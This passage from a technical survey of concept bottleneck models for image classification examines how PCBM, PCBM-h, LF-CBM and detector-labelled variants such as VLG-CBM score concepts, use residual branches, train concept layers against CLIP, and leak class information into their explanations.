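The numerator is the inner product (dot product) of the embedding h(x) and the concept vector c_i, and the denominator is the squared length of c_i. Multiplying c_i by its score gives the embedding's projection, the closest point to the embedding on the line through c_i. A score of 1 means that the projection equals c_i.

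Comparing scores between concepts is risky, because doubling the length of a concept vector halves all its scores. An SVM's vector is shorter when the gap between its two groups of examples is wider, so its length partly depends on how easy those examples were to separate. An image that scores 3 for stripes and 2 for snow therefore doesn't necessarily show more stripes than snow. A score of zero also doesn't necessarily mark the boundary between a concept being present and absent, because the SVM adds a constant to the inner product to make that decision, and the score formula leaves it out. The final layer can correct for both effects through its weights and its own constant, but a person reading the raw scores can't easily do so.

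In the notation of the shared pipeline, row i of the concept layer W_c is c_i divided by its squared length. Class labels don't affect this layer. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) write several kinds of bottleneck as versions of one training objective. In their scheme, PCBM has no concept loss and keeps the concept layer fixed at the ready-made vectors. Unlike joint training, training the sparse final layer therefore can't shift the scores towards whatever helps distinguish the classes.

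### Why the scores aren't coordinates

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the scoring step as a projection onto the space that the concept vectors span, but their formula projects onto each vector separately. The two projections give different results whenever the vectors aren't at right angles to one another, as is likely for related concepts.

Let the vector for "snow" be (1, 0) and the vector for "mountain" be (1, 1). They are 45 degrees apart, and their squared lengths are 1 and 2. For the embedding (2, 1), the snow score is 2/1 = 2 and the mountain score is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The embedding's coordinates in terms of these vectors are 1 and 1, since (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), so the scores are not coordinates. Multiplying each vector by its score and adding the results gives (3.5, 1.5) instead of the embedding.

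| Embedding | Snow score | Mountain score | Snow coordinate | Mountain coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | −1 |

The embedding (2, 0) is purely snow, yet it has a mountain score of 1 because the two vectors partly overlap. All three embeddings have the same snow score, although their snow coordinates range from 1 to 3. If a_j is the coordinate for concept j, the general relationship is

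$$s_i = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\, \frac{\langle c_j,\, c_i\rangle}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}$$

Each score is the concept's own coordinate plus a contribution from every other concept whose vector isn't at right angles to it.

Rocchi and colleagues picture a set of concepts as a cone containing every embedding formed by adding non-negative amounts of the concept vectors. The embedding (2, −1) lies outside the cone of snow and mountain because it needs a negative amount of mountain, yet both of its scores are positive. Two positive scores therefore don't establish that an embedding is a mixture of the two concepts.

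This has little effect on accuracy. If no concept vector is a linear combination of the others, a fixed matrix converts scores into coordinates and back, and a linear final layer can absorb that matrix into its weights. A penalty that favours sparse weights may still affect the two versions differently. But someone reading the explanation may take a mountain score that comes entirely from snow as evidence of a mountain.

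With enough concepts, the scores also stop restricting what reaches the final layer. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* that once there are as many independent concept vectors as entries in the embedding, the projection is invertible, so the scores contain everything the embedding did. They suggest keeping the number of concepts below that limit but above log₂ n for n classes, which is the fewest yes-or-no concepts that could tell the classes apart. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the minimum is seven.

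### PCBM-h: adding a path around the concepts

If the concept set is too small for the task, PCBM loses accuracy. PCBM-h, the hybrid version, makes up the loss with a residual branch, a second linear layer that reads the embedding directly. Its class scores are

$$\hat{y}(x) = \underbrace{W_F\, s(x) + b}_{\text{concept part}} \;+\; \underbrace{W_R\, h(x) + b_R}_{\text{residual branch}}$$

To train PCBM-h, Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train the concept part alone, exactly as in PCBM. They then freeze it and train the residual branch to reduce the remaining class error, with a mild penalty on large weights. The branch could classify the images without any concepts, so if both parts were trained together, the concept weights might contribute little to the prediction. Freezing keeps the concept weights the same as in PCBM, so deleting the branch gives back the original PCBM.

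The concept scores are themselves a linear function of the embedding, s(x) = W_c h(x), so the two parts combine into

$$\hat{y}(x) = (W_F W_c + W_R)\, h(x) + b + b_R$$

PCBM-h can represent any linear classifier on the embedding, including those that ignore the concepts, because setting W_R to V − W_F W_c reproduces a classifier with weight matrix V. As expected, it recovers most of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with labelled concepts, the residual branch raises accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, compared with 70.1% for a linear classifier on the embedding.

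The frozen weights can also give a misleading explanation. Suppose the concept part scores a bird at 4 for cardinal and −3 for crow, because of its red belly and cone-shaped beak. If the residual branch adds −5 to cardinal and 4 to crow, the totals are −1 and 1 and the model outputs crow. The concept weights still favour cardinal, and the reason the model chose crow is in the residual branch's few hundred unnamed numbers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the net effect of a concept in PCBM-h may differ from what its weight suggests.

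### How often the residual branch changes the answer

They hypothesised that the branch would change PCBM's prediction only where the concepts were insufficient, and they tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using the 170 labelled concepts. They grouped the test images by PCBM's confidence and measured, for each group, how often PCBM was right and how often PCBM-h made the same prediction as PCBM.

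The two models mostly agreed when PCBM was confident and disagreed mainly on its low-confidence predictions, which were also more likely to be wrong. The branch changed the model's confidence less when that confidence was already high. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report that every changed prediction corrected a mistake.

This is good evidence that the branch doesn't simply override the concepts on easy images. But it raised accuracy by 16 points on CIFAR-100 and 9.4 points on CIFAR-10, so it must have changed at least 16% and 9.4% of the predictions. For those images, the concept part predicted a different class from the one the user receives, so its scores and weights can't explain the final prediction. These are also the harder images, where a user might most want an explanation.

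Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the residual branch may dominate when the bottleneck is insufficient, and suggest that future work explicitly limit the branch. In a controlled test, removing a misleading concept helped PCBM-h less than it helped PCBM. They suggest that information about the concept remained in the branch.

### The objection to residual branches

Koh and colleagues had anticipated the problem in 2020. They considered adding a direct path from image to class for cases where the concept set is incomplete, but warned that this path might also carry information about the named concepts. If a user changes "red belly" from present to absent, the path still receives an embedding of a bird with a red belly, so the user can no longer change one concept in isolation. Koh and colleagues proposed restricting the path during training, for example with an adversarial loss that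 penalises it for using information about existing concepts. The only such restriction in PCBM-h is the penalty on large weights.

The LaBo and LF-CBM papers both reject the branch. In LaBo, Yang and colleagues argue that it amounts to combining a concept bottleneck with an ordinary end-to-end classifier and so undermines interpretability. In LF-CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues mark PCBM-h's features as not interpretable and leave it out of their accuracy table, which they restrict to fully interpretable models.

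The objection is right that PCBM-h's algebra allows the branch to replace the concepts entirely, but in the consistency analysis on two datasets, the branch left most predictions unchanged. Removing the branch doesn't guarantee a real bottleneck either. LaBo's default of 50 concepts per class gives 5,000 concepts on CIFAR-100, several times the length of the CLIP embedding used there. By Shang and colleagues' argument, so many scores could preserve the whole embedding. LaBo's positive weights still limit how the final layer can use it, though, and each input to that layer has a name that a person can check.

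*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) separates two meanings of "interpretable" that this dispute tends to conflate. A model can have an interpretable function, such as a weighted sum, and still have uninterpretable inputs. PCBM-h has an interpretable function because it adds two linear terms, but one term is computed from numbers that don't correspond to named concepts.

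They also define the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS), which generalizes the kind of check that Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran. SIS is the share of images for which a model gives the same answer after its side channel stops depending on the image. One way to compute it is to average over the side-channel values from the training images. Averaging differs slightly from deleting the PCBM-h branch, but a score near 100% likewise means that the concepts determine nearly every answer.

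Debot and Marra tested several models on celebrity faces and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even in the digit task, where the concepts gave both digits and some models could have computed the sum from them. A training penalty for disagreement between the answers with and without the side channel reduced this reliance. In a linear model that predicted whether a face was young, the penalty moved the largest weights from unnamed features to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

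They didn't run PCBM-h, and most of their models learn the concepts and the side channel together, so we can't tell from their results how PCBM-h would score. The results do show that a model may need a side channel even when its concept set is complete. Suppose a class is correct when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express that rule, so a linear final layer can't apply it using those concepts alone. Part of what a PCBM-h branch adds may similarly be combinations of concepts already on the list.

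### Turning the residual into named concepts

Shang and colleagues try to keep the accuracy of a residual branch while making what it learns interpretable. Their Res-CBM starts with concepts from ConceptNet and a general concept library, represented by CLIP's text vectors. It learns a small number of extra vectors, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for CIFAR-100, and projects each image onto them as if they were concepts. These vectors replace a residual layer that takes the whole embedding as input. For each batch, training first updates the classifier on the named concepts, then freezes it and updates the extra vectors and their weights.

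At this stage the extra vectors have no names. The method removes them one at a time and replaces each with a new vector that begins near the average of the existing concept vectors. It trains the replacement with two losses, one for correct classification and one for similarity to the nearest few entries in a candidate list of nouns and adjectives. On a fruit dataset, the method added "rough", which helped distinguish hawthorns from peaches. On an animal dataset, it added "nectar", which separated honeybees from dragonflies.

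Once no unnamed vectors remain, Res-CBM reaches 88.03% on CIFAR-10 and 67.91% on CIFAR-100. Shang and colleagues report that this readable model beats the hybrid PCBM-h, which reached 87.57% and 66.83% in their own runs. On CIFAR-100, however, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported a higher figure for PCBM-h, 69.1%, using CLIP concepts.

The names of discovered concepts are also less reliable than those of concepts from ConceptNet. A ConceptNet concept uses the text vector of its own name, whereas a discovered vector only has to be similar to several candidate words and improve accuracy, so it may carry information that none of those words describes. For example, "nectar" is a doubtful name for something that a photograph of a bee shows.

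Res-CBM does less well on fine-grained classes. On CUB, the discovered concepts raised accuracy from 59.87% to 62.43%, but a linear classifier on the same CLIP embedding reached 72.14%. Shang and colleagues attribute such gaps to a candidate list of common words, which can't capture subtle differences between species, and suggest building specialised lists. Finding the concepts one at a time also lengthens training.

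### Letting corrections reach the residual

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, leave the residual unnamed and address Koh and colleagues' warning directly. Their model, Res-SCBM, predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept scores and the residual values for each image, including how strongly they vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model updates the residual to match. For one concept and one residual value, the expected residual moves by

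$$\frac{\text{covariance of concept and residual}}{\text{variance of concept}} \times (\text{corrected score} - \text{predicted score})$$

If a concept score has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the residual, raising the score by 3 raises the expected residual by 1.5. In PCBM-h, the same correction would leave the residual unchanged.

To test this with missing concepts, Marcou and colleagues cut CUB's 112 concepts to 22. A comparable model without a residual reached 49.0% accuracy, and Res-SCBM with 20 residual values reached 68.2%. When they corrected all 22 concepts, Res-SCBM's accuracy rose above 90%. A linear classifier given only the true values of those concepts reaches 84.9%, so the residual added information without overriding the corrections.

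Res-SCBM doesn't achieve this through the joint distribution alone. Its training also includes a loss that penalizes wrong class predictions made after all the concepts have been corrected. When Marcou and colleagues removed that loss and increased the residual from 20 values to 500, correcting concepts hardly changed the accuracy. With the loss, the larger model responded to corrections about as well as the small one. This result is worrying for PCBM-h, whose residual branch takes the entire embedding as input and has no such loss. However, PCBM-h trains its concept part first, and the experiment didn't test PCBM-h.

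Res-SCBM isn't a drop-in replacement for PCBM-h, because its training uses the true concept values of every training image.

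## LF-CBM: training a concept layer to match CLIP's scores

The text version of PCBM works only with CLIP's own image encoder. LF-CBM can use other backbones because it compares scores instead of vectors. CLIP scores every training image for every concept, and a linear concept layer on the other backbone is trained so that its scores rise and fall with CLIP's across images.

### CLIP-Dissect: finding a name for a neuron

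LF-CBM takes its training objective from *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a method for describing what single neurons in a trained vision network respond to. A neuron here is any unit that outputs one number per image, its activation. The method uses a collection of images without concept labels and a list of candidate words. CLIP scores every image against every word, and the network processes the same images to produce the neuron's activation on each one. The method then labels the neuron with the word whose CLIP scores are most similar to those activations. For example, a neuron that is very active on the images that score highest for "stripes" and nearly inactive on the rest gets the label "stripes".

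CLIP-Dissect can label a neuron correctly even when none of the images it uses shows the concept. Oikarinen and Weng used CIFAR-100's training images, which include no dogs or birds, to label neurons in a network trained on ImageNet. CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed to 46 of the 118 neurons that detect dog breeds, and the correct species to 22 of the 59 that detect birds. It identified heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Apparently CLIP and the network respond to the same faint resemblances. This helps with labeling neurons but can be a problem for a bottleneck, because a neuron can closely match CLIP's scores for "heron" on a set of images that contains no herons.

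CLIP-Dissect holds the neuron fixed and searches for a word. LF-CBM holds the word fixed and adjusts the neuron.

### Training the concept layer

Suppose there are N training images and M concepts. CLIP's scores form an N × M matrix P, where column k contains the scores for concept k on all N images. These scores are the surrogate concept labels.

The backbone then processes the same images, and LF-CBM saves the embedding h(x) of each. The concept layer W_c starts with random weights, one row w_k for each concept. The activation of neuron k on an image is the dot product of w_k with the embedding, and its activations on all the training images make up a list

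$$q_k = \big(w_k \cdot h(x_1),\; \dots,\; w_k \cdot h(x_N)\big)$$

Training adjusts w_k to make this list similar to column k of P, by minimising

$$L(W_c) = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} \text{sim}\big(q_k,\, P_{:,k}\big)$$

Oikarinen and colleagues train the concept layer with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, and stop when the similarity on validation images starts to fall. The backbone and CLIP stay fixed.

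Each term of the sum contains only one row of W_c, so the loss splits into M separate problems, one per concept. It has no penalty for two neurons responding to the same images. If CLIP scores the same photographs highly for both "snow" and "mountain", both neurons will learn to respond to those photographs.

### The cosine-cubed similarity

The remaining choice is how to measure similarity between two lists of N numbers. LF-CBM uses a function that its authors call cosine cubed. It standardises each list by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, raises every entry to the third power, and takes the cosine of the results:

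$$\text{sim}(q, p) = \frac{\bar q^{\,3} \cdot \bar p^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert \bar p^{\,3}\rVert}$$

The bars mark the standardised lists. The value lies between −1 and 1.

An example with five images and invented numbers shows the effect of cubing. CLIP's scores for "red belly" have a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.0228. Image 1 scores 0.28, so its standardised score is 1.75, and the cube of that is 5.40. Neurons A and B are two candidates for the "red belly" neuron.

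| Image | CLIP's score | Neuron A | Neuron B | CLIP, cubed | A, cubed | B, cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 10 | 7 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 10 | 0.08 | −0.67 | 5.40 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 4 | 5 | −0.08 | −0.67 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 7 | 4 | −0.67 | 0.08 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 5 | 4 | −0.67 | −0.08 | −0.67 |

Neuron A activates most on the image with CLIP's highest score, but it orders the other four differently from CLIP. Neuron B matches CLIP on images 3, 4 and 5 but reverses the top two.

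| Similarity with CLIP's scores | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine of the raw lists | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cosine after standardising | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Cosine cubed | 0.97 | 0.06 |

Plain cosine barely distinguishes the two neurons. It would also give a useless neuron that outputs 6 for every image a score of 0.996, higher than either, because CLIP's raw scores are nearly constant. The numbers here are invented, but *Local–Global Aware Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Image Classification* describes CLIP's actual raw scores as uniformly low and poorly discriminative across concepts. Standardising removes the shared level and leaves only the differences between images, which a constant neuron cannot match.

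After standardising, B is slightly ahead. Cubing puts B far behind, because image 1 then accounts for 97% of the squared length of CLIP's list, up from 62%. Oikarinen and colleagues say they need the third power to make the similarity more sensitive to highly activating inputs.

In a real training set, no single image has that much influence, but a small minority of images together do. If a concept's scores were normally distributed, the 4.6% of images more than two standard deviations from the mean would account for 26% of the squared length before cubing and 78% after.

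Cubing suits concepts that appear in only a few images, such as "a diving tank", because the order of the thousands of images without one is mostly noise. But cubing keeps the sign of each number, so it gives unusually low scores as much weight as unusually high ones. It also makes the layer depend on CLIP being right about the extremes. If image 2 really had the redder belly, B would be the better neuron, but the loss would still push the layer towards A.

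*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reuses the cosine-cubed loss but computes it separately for each small batch of images. The smaller the batch, the more one image can influence the loss, as in the five-image example, where one photograph almost entirely determines it.

The similarity ignores scale, so doubling all of a neuron's weights does not change the loss. LF-CBM therefore standardises each neuron's activations over the training images after training the layer. A score of 2 for "red belly" means two standard deviations above the training average, which makes scores easier to compare between concepts than PCBM's are. A score of zero means the concept is at its average level, not that it is absent. If nearly every photograph in a dataset showed grass, many of them would still have a negative score for "grass".

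### Comparing similarity functions

Oikarinen and colleagues checked the new function by testing whether CLIP-Dissect could use it to identify neurons whose meaning they already knew. The final layer of a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet has one neuron for each class, so the right label for each neuron is its class name. Top-1 accuracy is the share of neurons for which CLIP-Dissect picks the right name out of all 1,000.

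| Images used | Cosine | Cosine cubed | SoftWPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, training | 8.5% | 31.0% | 46.2% |
| Broden | 5.7% | 49.4% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet, validation | 15.9% | 87.4% | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation and Broden | 11.4% | 85.5% | 95.4% |
| Average | 10.4% | 63.3% | 76.8% |

SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information) gave the best results of the four functions in the original CLIP-Dissect paper. It uses only the 100 images on which a neuron is most active. For each candidate word, it uses CLIP to estimate the probability that the word fits all of those images, and it discounts words that also fit other neurons' images. SoftWPMI weights the images by rank, and ranks change in jumps, so a small change to a neuron's weights usually leaves the result unchanged and gives gradient descent no useful gradient. LF-CBM uses cosine cubed instead because it changes smoothly,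 although its naming accuracy is 13 points lower.

The sacrifice may be smaller than it looks. Another version of the test used the 20,000 most common English words as candidates and measured how close the chosen word was in meaning to the class name. Cosine cubed and SoftWPMI tied at 0.452 on this measure, while plain cosine scored 0.258.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the jump from 10% to 63% comes from the cubing, because cosine cubed also subtracts the mean from each list, while the plain cosine works on raw lists. Later work by two of the same researchers suggests that subtracting the mean matters a great deal. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) added 1 to every activation of the concept neurons in an original concept bottleneck model trained on CUB, then measured how reliably each similarity function scored correct names above incorrect ones,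 with 1 as a perfect result. Plain cosine dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while correlation, which is the cosine after subtracting the means, stayed at 0.89.

Across tests on vision and language models, correlation had the best average rank of the 18 functions examined. Cosine cubed wasn't among them, so we can't tell whether a concept layer trained on plain correlation would do as well as LF-CBM's. Naming a trained neuron is also easier than training one, and the best function for naming may not be the best loss.

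### Removing neurons that don't match

Some neurons still don't match their targets after training. LF-CBM therefore computes the cosine-cubed similarity again on validation images and deletes every neuron below 0.45, along with its row of W_c. This is the last of the five filters on the concept set. In the example above, it would remove neuron B but keep neuron A. Without this step, the final layer would use a number labelled "a coffee mug" that has little to do with CLIP's scores for coffee mugs.

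Oikarinen and colleagues chose the 0.45 threshold by hand because neurons seemed interpretable at that level. In their ImageNet ablation, turning this filter off raised the number of concepts from 4,380 to 4,462, so it removed fewer than 2% of the concepts that had passed the other filters.

A high similarity shows that the neuron's activations match CLIP's scores, but those scores can be wrong about the image. If CLIP mistakenly finds a "tail" in a picture of a cat's face, a neuron that reproduces this error passes the test, while a neuron that responded only to visible tails would have a lower similarity and might be deleted. The test can detect a concept layer that has failed to learn from CLIP, but it can't detect CLIP's own errors.

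### Why any backbone works

LF-CBM compares lists that have one entry per training image, so their length is N regardless of the dimensions of the backbone's embeddings or CLIP's vectors. The method never takes the dot product of a text vector with another model's embedding. It requires only that the backbone produce a vector for each training image.

Oikarinen and colleagues used one of CLIP's own image encoders as the backbone for the CIFAR datasets, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for both ImageNet and Places365, and a smaller ResNet trained on CUB's bird species for CUB. For Places365, the bottleneck therefore had to recognise scenes using a backbone that had learned to recognise objects.

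The choice of backbone still matters. The concept layer is linear, so it can match CLIP's scores only as far as a weighted sum of the embedding's features can recover the relevant information. If the embedding doesn't encode colour, no choice of w_k will produce a good "orange fins" neuron.

At the other extreme, the backbone can be the same model that produces the scores. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs LF-CBM this way as a baseline, with one version of CLIP in both roles. If the embedding is CLIP's final image vector, setting w_k to the text vector for concept k reproduces CLIP's scores almost exactly, which leaves little for training to improve. The model is then close to LaBo, whose concept layer *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes as fixed. LF-CBM's training step is therefore useful only when the backbone is a different model.

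With a backbone other than CLIP, LF-CBM needs CLIP only during training. A new image goes through just the backbone, the concept layer and the final layer. Sammani and colleagues remove CLIP from training as well. They align an existing classifier's distribution over its classes with a distribution derived from the text of the class names, and they applied this to more than 40 image classifiers.

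### Where class labels come in

The concept layer's loss is computed from images, concept phrases and CLIP's scores, without class labels. As in PCBM, the class loss therefore can't change the concept scores.

Class information still enters training in other ways. GPT-3 wrote the concept list from the class names. On CUB and ImageNet, the backbone had also learned from labels for the same classes that the bottleneck later predicts. An embedding trained to separate 200 species is likely to place all the cardinals close together, so a linear neuron may match CLIP's scores for "red belly" most easily by detecting cardinals and a few other red birds. Matching CLIP's scores may not prevent this, since *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) finds that those scores on CUB reflect the class more than the visible concept.

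### What it costs to train

All of LF-CBM's models were trained on a single Nvidia Tesla P100, a GPU that was already several years old. A full run took between a few minutes and 20 hours, depending on the dataset. Most of that time was spent running the training images through the backbone and CLIP and saving the results, which only has to be done once per dataset. After that, training a new model took less than four hours, even on ImageNet.

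LF-CBM can use so many concepts because each one adds little computation. ImageNet's score matrix has 5.8 billion entries, but filling it takes only about 1.3 million CLIP encodings, one for each image and each phrase, followed by dot products. Adding a concept means encoding one more phrase and computing one more column. Storage is a more practical limit, since the matrix takes up about 23 gigabytes at four bytes per score. The concept layer is small by comparison, with 2,048 weights per concept and 9.2 million in total.

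### Where CLIP is a poor teacher

Oikarinen and colleagues say that LF-CBM works best where CLIP works well, and that it may do worse on small datasets that require specialist knowledge, such as medical ones. If such a dataset has concept labels, they recommend using them to train an original concept bottleneck model or a PCBM. Oikarinen and Weng gave a similar warning earlier about CLIP-Dissect, using astronomical images as their example. Another limitation is that CLIP can only score concepts that are put into words, and telling two species of snake apart may depend on fine patterns that are hard to describe in a phrase.

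*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2025) measures how far CLIP, without further training, falls short of a model trained on concept labels. It uses two medical datasets that have these labels. One has 10,198 images of white blood cells and 29 concepts, such as the shape of the nucleus. The other has 200 images of skin lesions and eight concepts. The figures are F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the concepts that are present and rarely reports one that isn't.

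| Source of concept predictions | Blood cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on concept labels | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| CLIP | 41.4 | 33.0 |
| BioMedCLIP | 12.2 | 43.8 |
| Model trained on class-level probabilities | 79.0 | 69.0 |

BioMedCLIP is a CLIP-type model trained on biomedical images and text. Oikarinen and Weng expected that users could replace CLIP with a better or more specialised model without changing LF-CBM's training. On skin lesions, BioMedCLIP is better than CLIP, though still far behind the model trained on labels. On blood cells, it looks much worse.

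These figures probably overstate the problem for LF-CBM. An F1 score depends on the cut-off used to decide whether each concept is present. On blood cells, BioMedCLIP got 56% of these individual decisions right and CLIP got 41%, even though BioMedCLIP had the lower F1 score. That would happen if BioMedCLIP labelled nearly every concept absent. LF-CBM standardises the scores and uses no cut-off, so a model that scores every image too low can still be usable for training if it puts the images in the right order, which Nahiduzzaman and colleagues didn't test.

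*Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* gives an example of the swap. The model sorts colonoscopy images into three classes. BiomedCLIP scores 508 images for 62 concepts, and a linear concept layer on an ImageNet-pretrained backbone learns from those scores. The method divides each image into overlapping patches and keeps the highest patch score for each concept, so that a small feature isn't lost in the background. It also trains the backbone along with the other layers, so it isn't a post-hoc bottleneck.

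The last row of the table shows Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' own method, which does not use a CLIP-like teacher. Instead, it uses the probability that each concept appears in each class. For five types of blood cell and 29 concepts, that is 145 numbers, which a specialist could supply in one sitting. The method's concept predictions are much closer than CLIP's to those of the fully supervised model. But it uses the class label of every training image to train the concept scores, so it loses the separation between concepts and classes that LF-CBM's loss maintains.

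## Concept labels from object detectors and concepts found inside the network

LF-CBM's concept layer learns to score images the way CLIP does, so it also learns CLIP's mistakes. Some later methods replace CLIP's scores with yes-or-no labels from an object detector, which has to mark where in the image it found the concept. Others drop the written list of concepts and instead find recurring patterns in the network's features, then name them.

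### Labels from Grounding DINO

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that takes an image and some phrases, draws boxes around the regions it matches to each phrase, and gives each box a confidence score.

VLG-CBM gets its concept phrases from a language model, prompted as for LF-CBM, but also records which class each phrase came from. For each training image of class y, the method gives Grounding DINO the image and S_y, the list of phrases for that class, and discards every box with a confidence below 0.15. The image's label for a concept is 1 if a box for that concept remains and 0 otherwise. The method then drops any concept that has no box in any image. Srivastava and colleagues rely on this step to remove non-visual concepts such as "loud music", which passed LF-CBM's filters.

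The concept layer then learns to predict the labels from the backbone's embedding. If o is the label for one image and one concept, and p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, the loss is the binary cross-entropy

$$-\big[\,o \log p + (1-o)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

The binary cross-entropy loss for a prediction of 0.9 is 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if it is 0. An image shows only a few of the hundreds of concepts, so most labels are 0. Srivastava and colleagues therefore give the positive labels extra weight.

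The boxes also provide extra training images. Training sometimes crops an image to one of its boxes and sets the label to 1 for that box's concept and 0 for all others. A crop of a cardinal's beak is labelled "cone-shaped beak" but not "red belly", although the full photograph has both labels. This should make the layer less likely to recognise the beak by the rest of the bird. It can also create false labels, since a box around the belly may well include part of a wing, and any wing concept would still be set to 0.

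The finished model needs neither the detector nor the language model to classify a new image. Like LF-CBM, it works with any backbone, needs no human concept labels and standardises the concept scores. Srivastava and colleagues' explanations put "NOT" in front of a concept with a negative score, but strictly such a score only means that the concept is less evident than usual.

To check the detector, they compared its labels with CUB's, using the attribute list from Koh and colleagues. At a confidence threshold of 0.15, recall was 0.97, so Grounding DINO found nearly all the concepts CUB marks as present. Precision was 0.72, so more than a quarter of its detections were wrong by CUB's labels. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.87, but precision stayed between 0.71 and 0.72. The stricter threshold removed correct and incorrect detections in about the same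 proportion, which suggests that confidence in this range is a poor guide to whether a detection is correct.

### How the class gets into the concept labels

VLG-CBM asks the detector about an image's own class list and nothing else. If d_ij is 1 when Grounding DINO would find concept j in image i, the label is

$$o_{ij} = \mathbf{1}\big[\,s_j \in S_{y_i}\big]\cdot d_{ij}$$

The first factor depends only on the image's class: it is 1 if concept s_j is on the list for that class and 0 otherwise. Suppose the language model listed "red belly" for the cardinal and "scarlet body" for the scarlet tanager. Every tanager then has the label 0 for "red belly", however red its belly is, because the detector was not run for that concept on tanager images. To fit these labels, the concept layer has to tell cardinals from tanagers, and the easiest way is to recognise cardinals.

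Koh and colleagues' majority vote also gave CUB labels that depend on the species, but a 0 there meant that most annotators hadn't seen the attribute on that species. In VLG-CBM, a 0 may only mean that the language model didn't list the attribute for that species.

To measure how much this matters, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, replaced every concept in a CUB model with a nonsense phrase such as "bird pizza", keeping the number of concepts and their assignment to classes the same. Grounding DINO still drew boxes for some of these phrases, and the resulting model came close to the accuracy of the original black-box classifier while using only one or two concepts per prediction. The names contributed nothing, so the accuracy must have come from the assignment of concepts to classes.

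Srivastava and colleagues tried to limit information leakage by allowing each class only a few nonzero weights, an approach they support with a theorem about random concept layers. That limit doesn't help here, because if a single score can identify the class, the final layer can be accurate using only one score per class.

The obvious fix is to run the detector for every concept on every image. When De Santis and colleagues did this on CUB, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and nonsense concepts, and the real ones gave slightly higher accuracy when the model could use only a few. This method takes a lot of compute because Grounding DINO accepts at most 256 tokens of text at a time, so a long list of concepts requires several passes. They estimate that ImageNet would take about 300 GPU-days.

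The repaired labels were also hard to learn. The concept layer's average AUC on test images was 62%. AUC is the probability that an image labelled with a concept gets a higher score for that concept than an image without that label, so 50% is chance. The class lists may have been hiding the detector's errors, because they prevent it from reporting a cardinal's features on a crow. This result is hard to reconcile with the good recall and precision that Srivastava and colleagues found, but the two studies used different concept lists and reference labels.

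*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different detector, OWLv2, but still prompts it only with the concepts for the image's own class.

### Setting the detector's threshold with a guarantee

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep Grounding DINO and the class lists but replace the fixed threshold, because it comes with no guarantee. They use conformal risk control, a statistical method that tunes a setting, here λ, on held-out images so that the expected loss on a new image stays below a limit chosen by the user. The method accepts a box if its confidence is at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ accepts more boxes.

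They define three losses on the set of concepts accepted for an image:

- Discriminability compares the image's similarity to the accepted concepts with its similarity to all the concepts of other classes.
- Coverage is the average distance from each concept on the class's list to the nearest accepted one.
- Diversity compares the distances among the accepted concepts with the distances among all the concepts on the class's list.

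For a loss with limit α and N held-out images, the method finds the smallest λ at which the average loss is no more than

$$\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

With α = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the average must be at most 0.0991. The small margin below α allows for the limited number of held-out images. The method then uses the largest of the three values of λ, which satisfies all three limits. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the held-out ones.

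The guarantee covers only these losses, though, and none of them measures whether a label is correct. Accepting another box never increases any of the three, even if the concept isn't in the image. A false detection of "hooked beak" improves coverage as much as a true one. The theorem therefore protects against accepting too few concepts, but the problem in Srivastava and colleagues' check was too many false ones.

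The discriminability loss also can vary only slightly when there are many classes. If CUB's 200 species have concept lists of similar length, the similarity from a species' accepted concepts is at most about 1/199 of the similarity from all other species' concepts. The loss then stays near 0.995 even if the method accepts every concept.

Strict thresholds leave the concept layer with few positive examples of some concepts. Li and Huai create more by copying a patch that shows the concept into other training images of the associated class, where it won't cover a concept they have already accepted. However, this ties the concept to its class, just as the class lists do.

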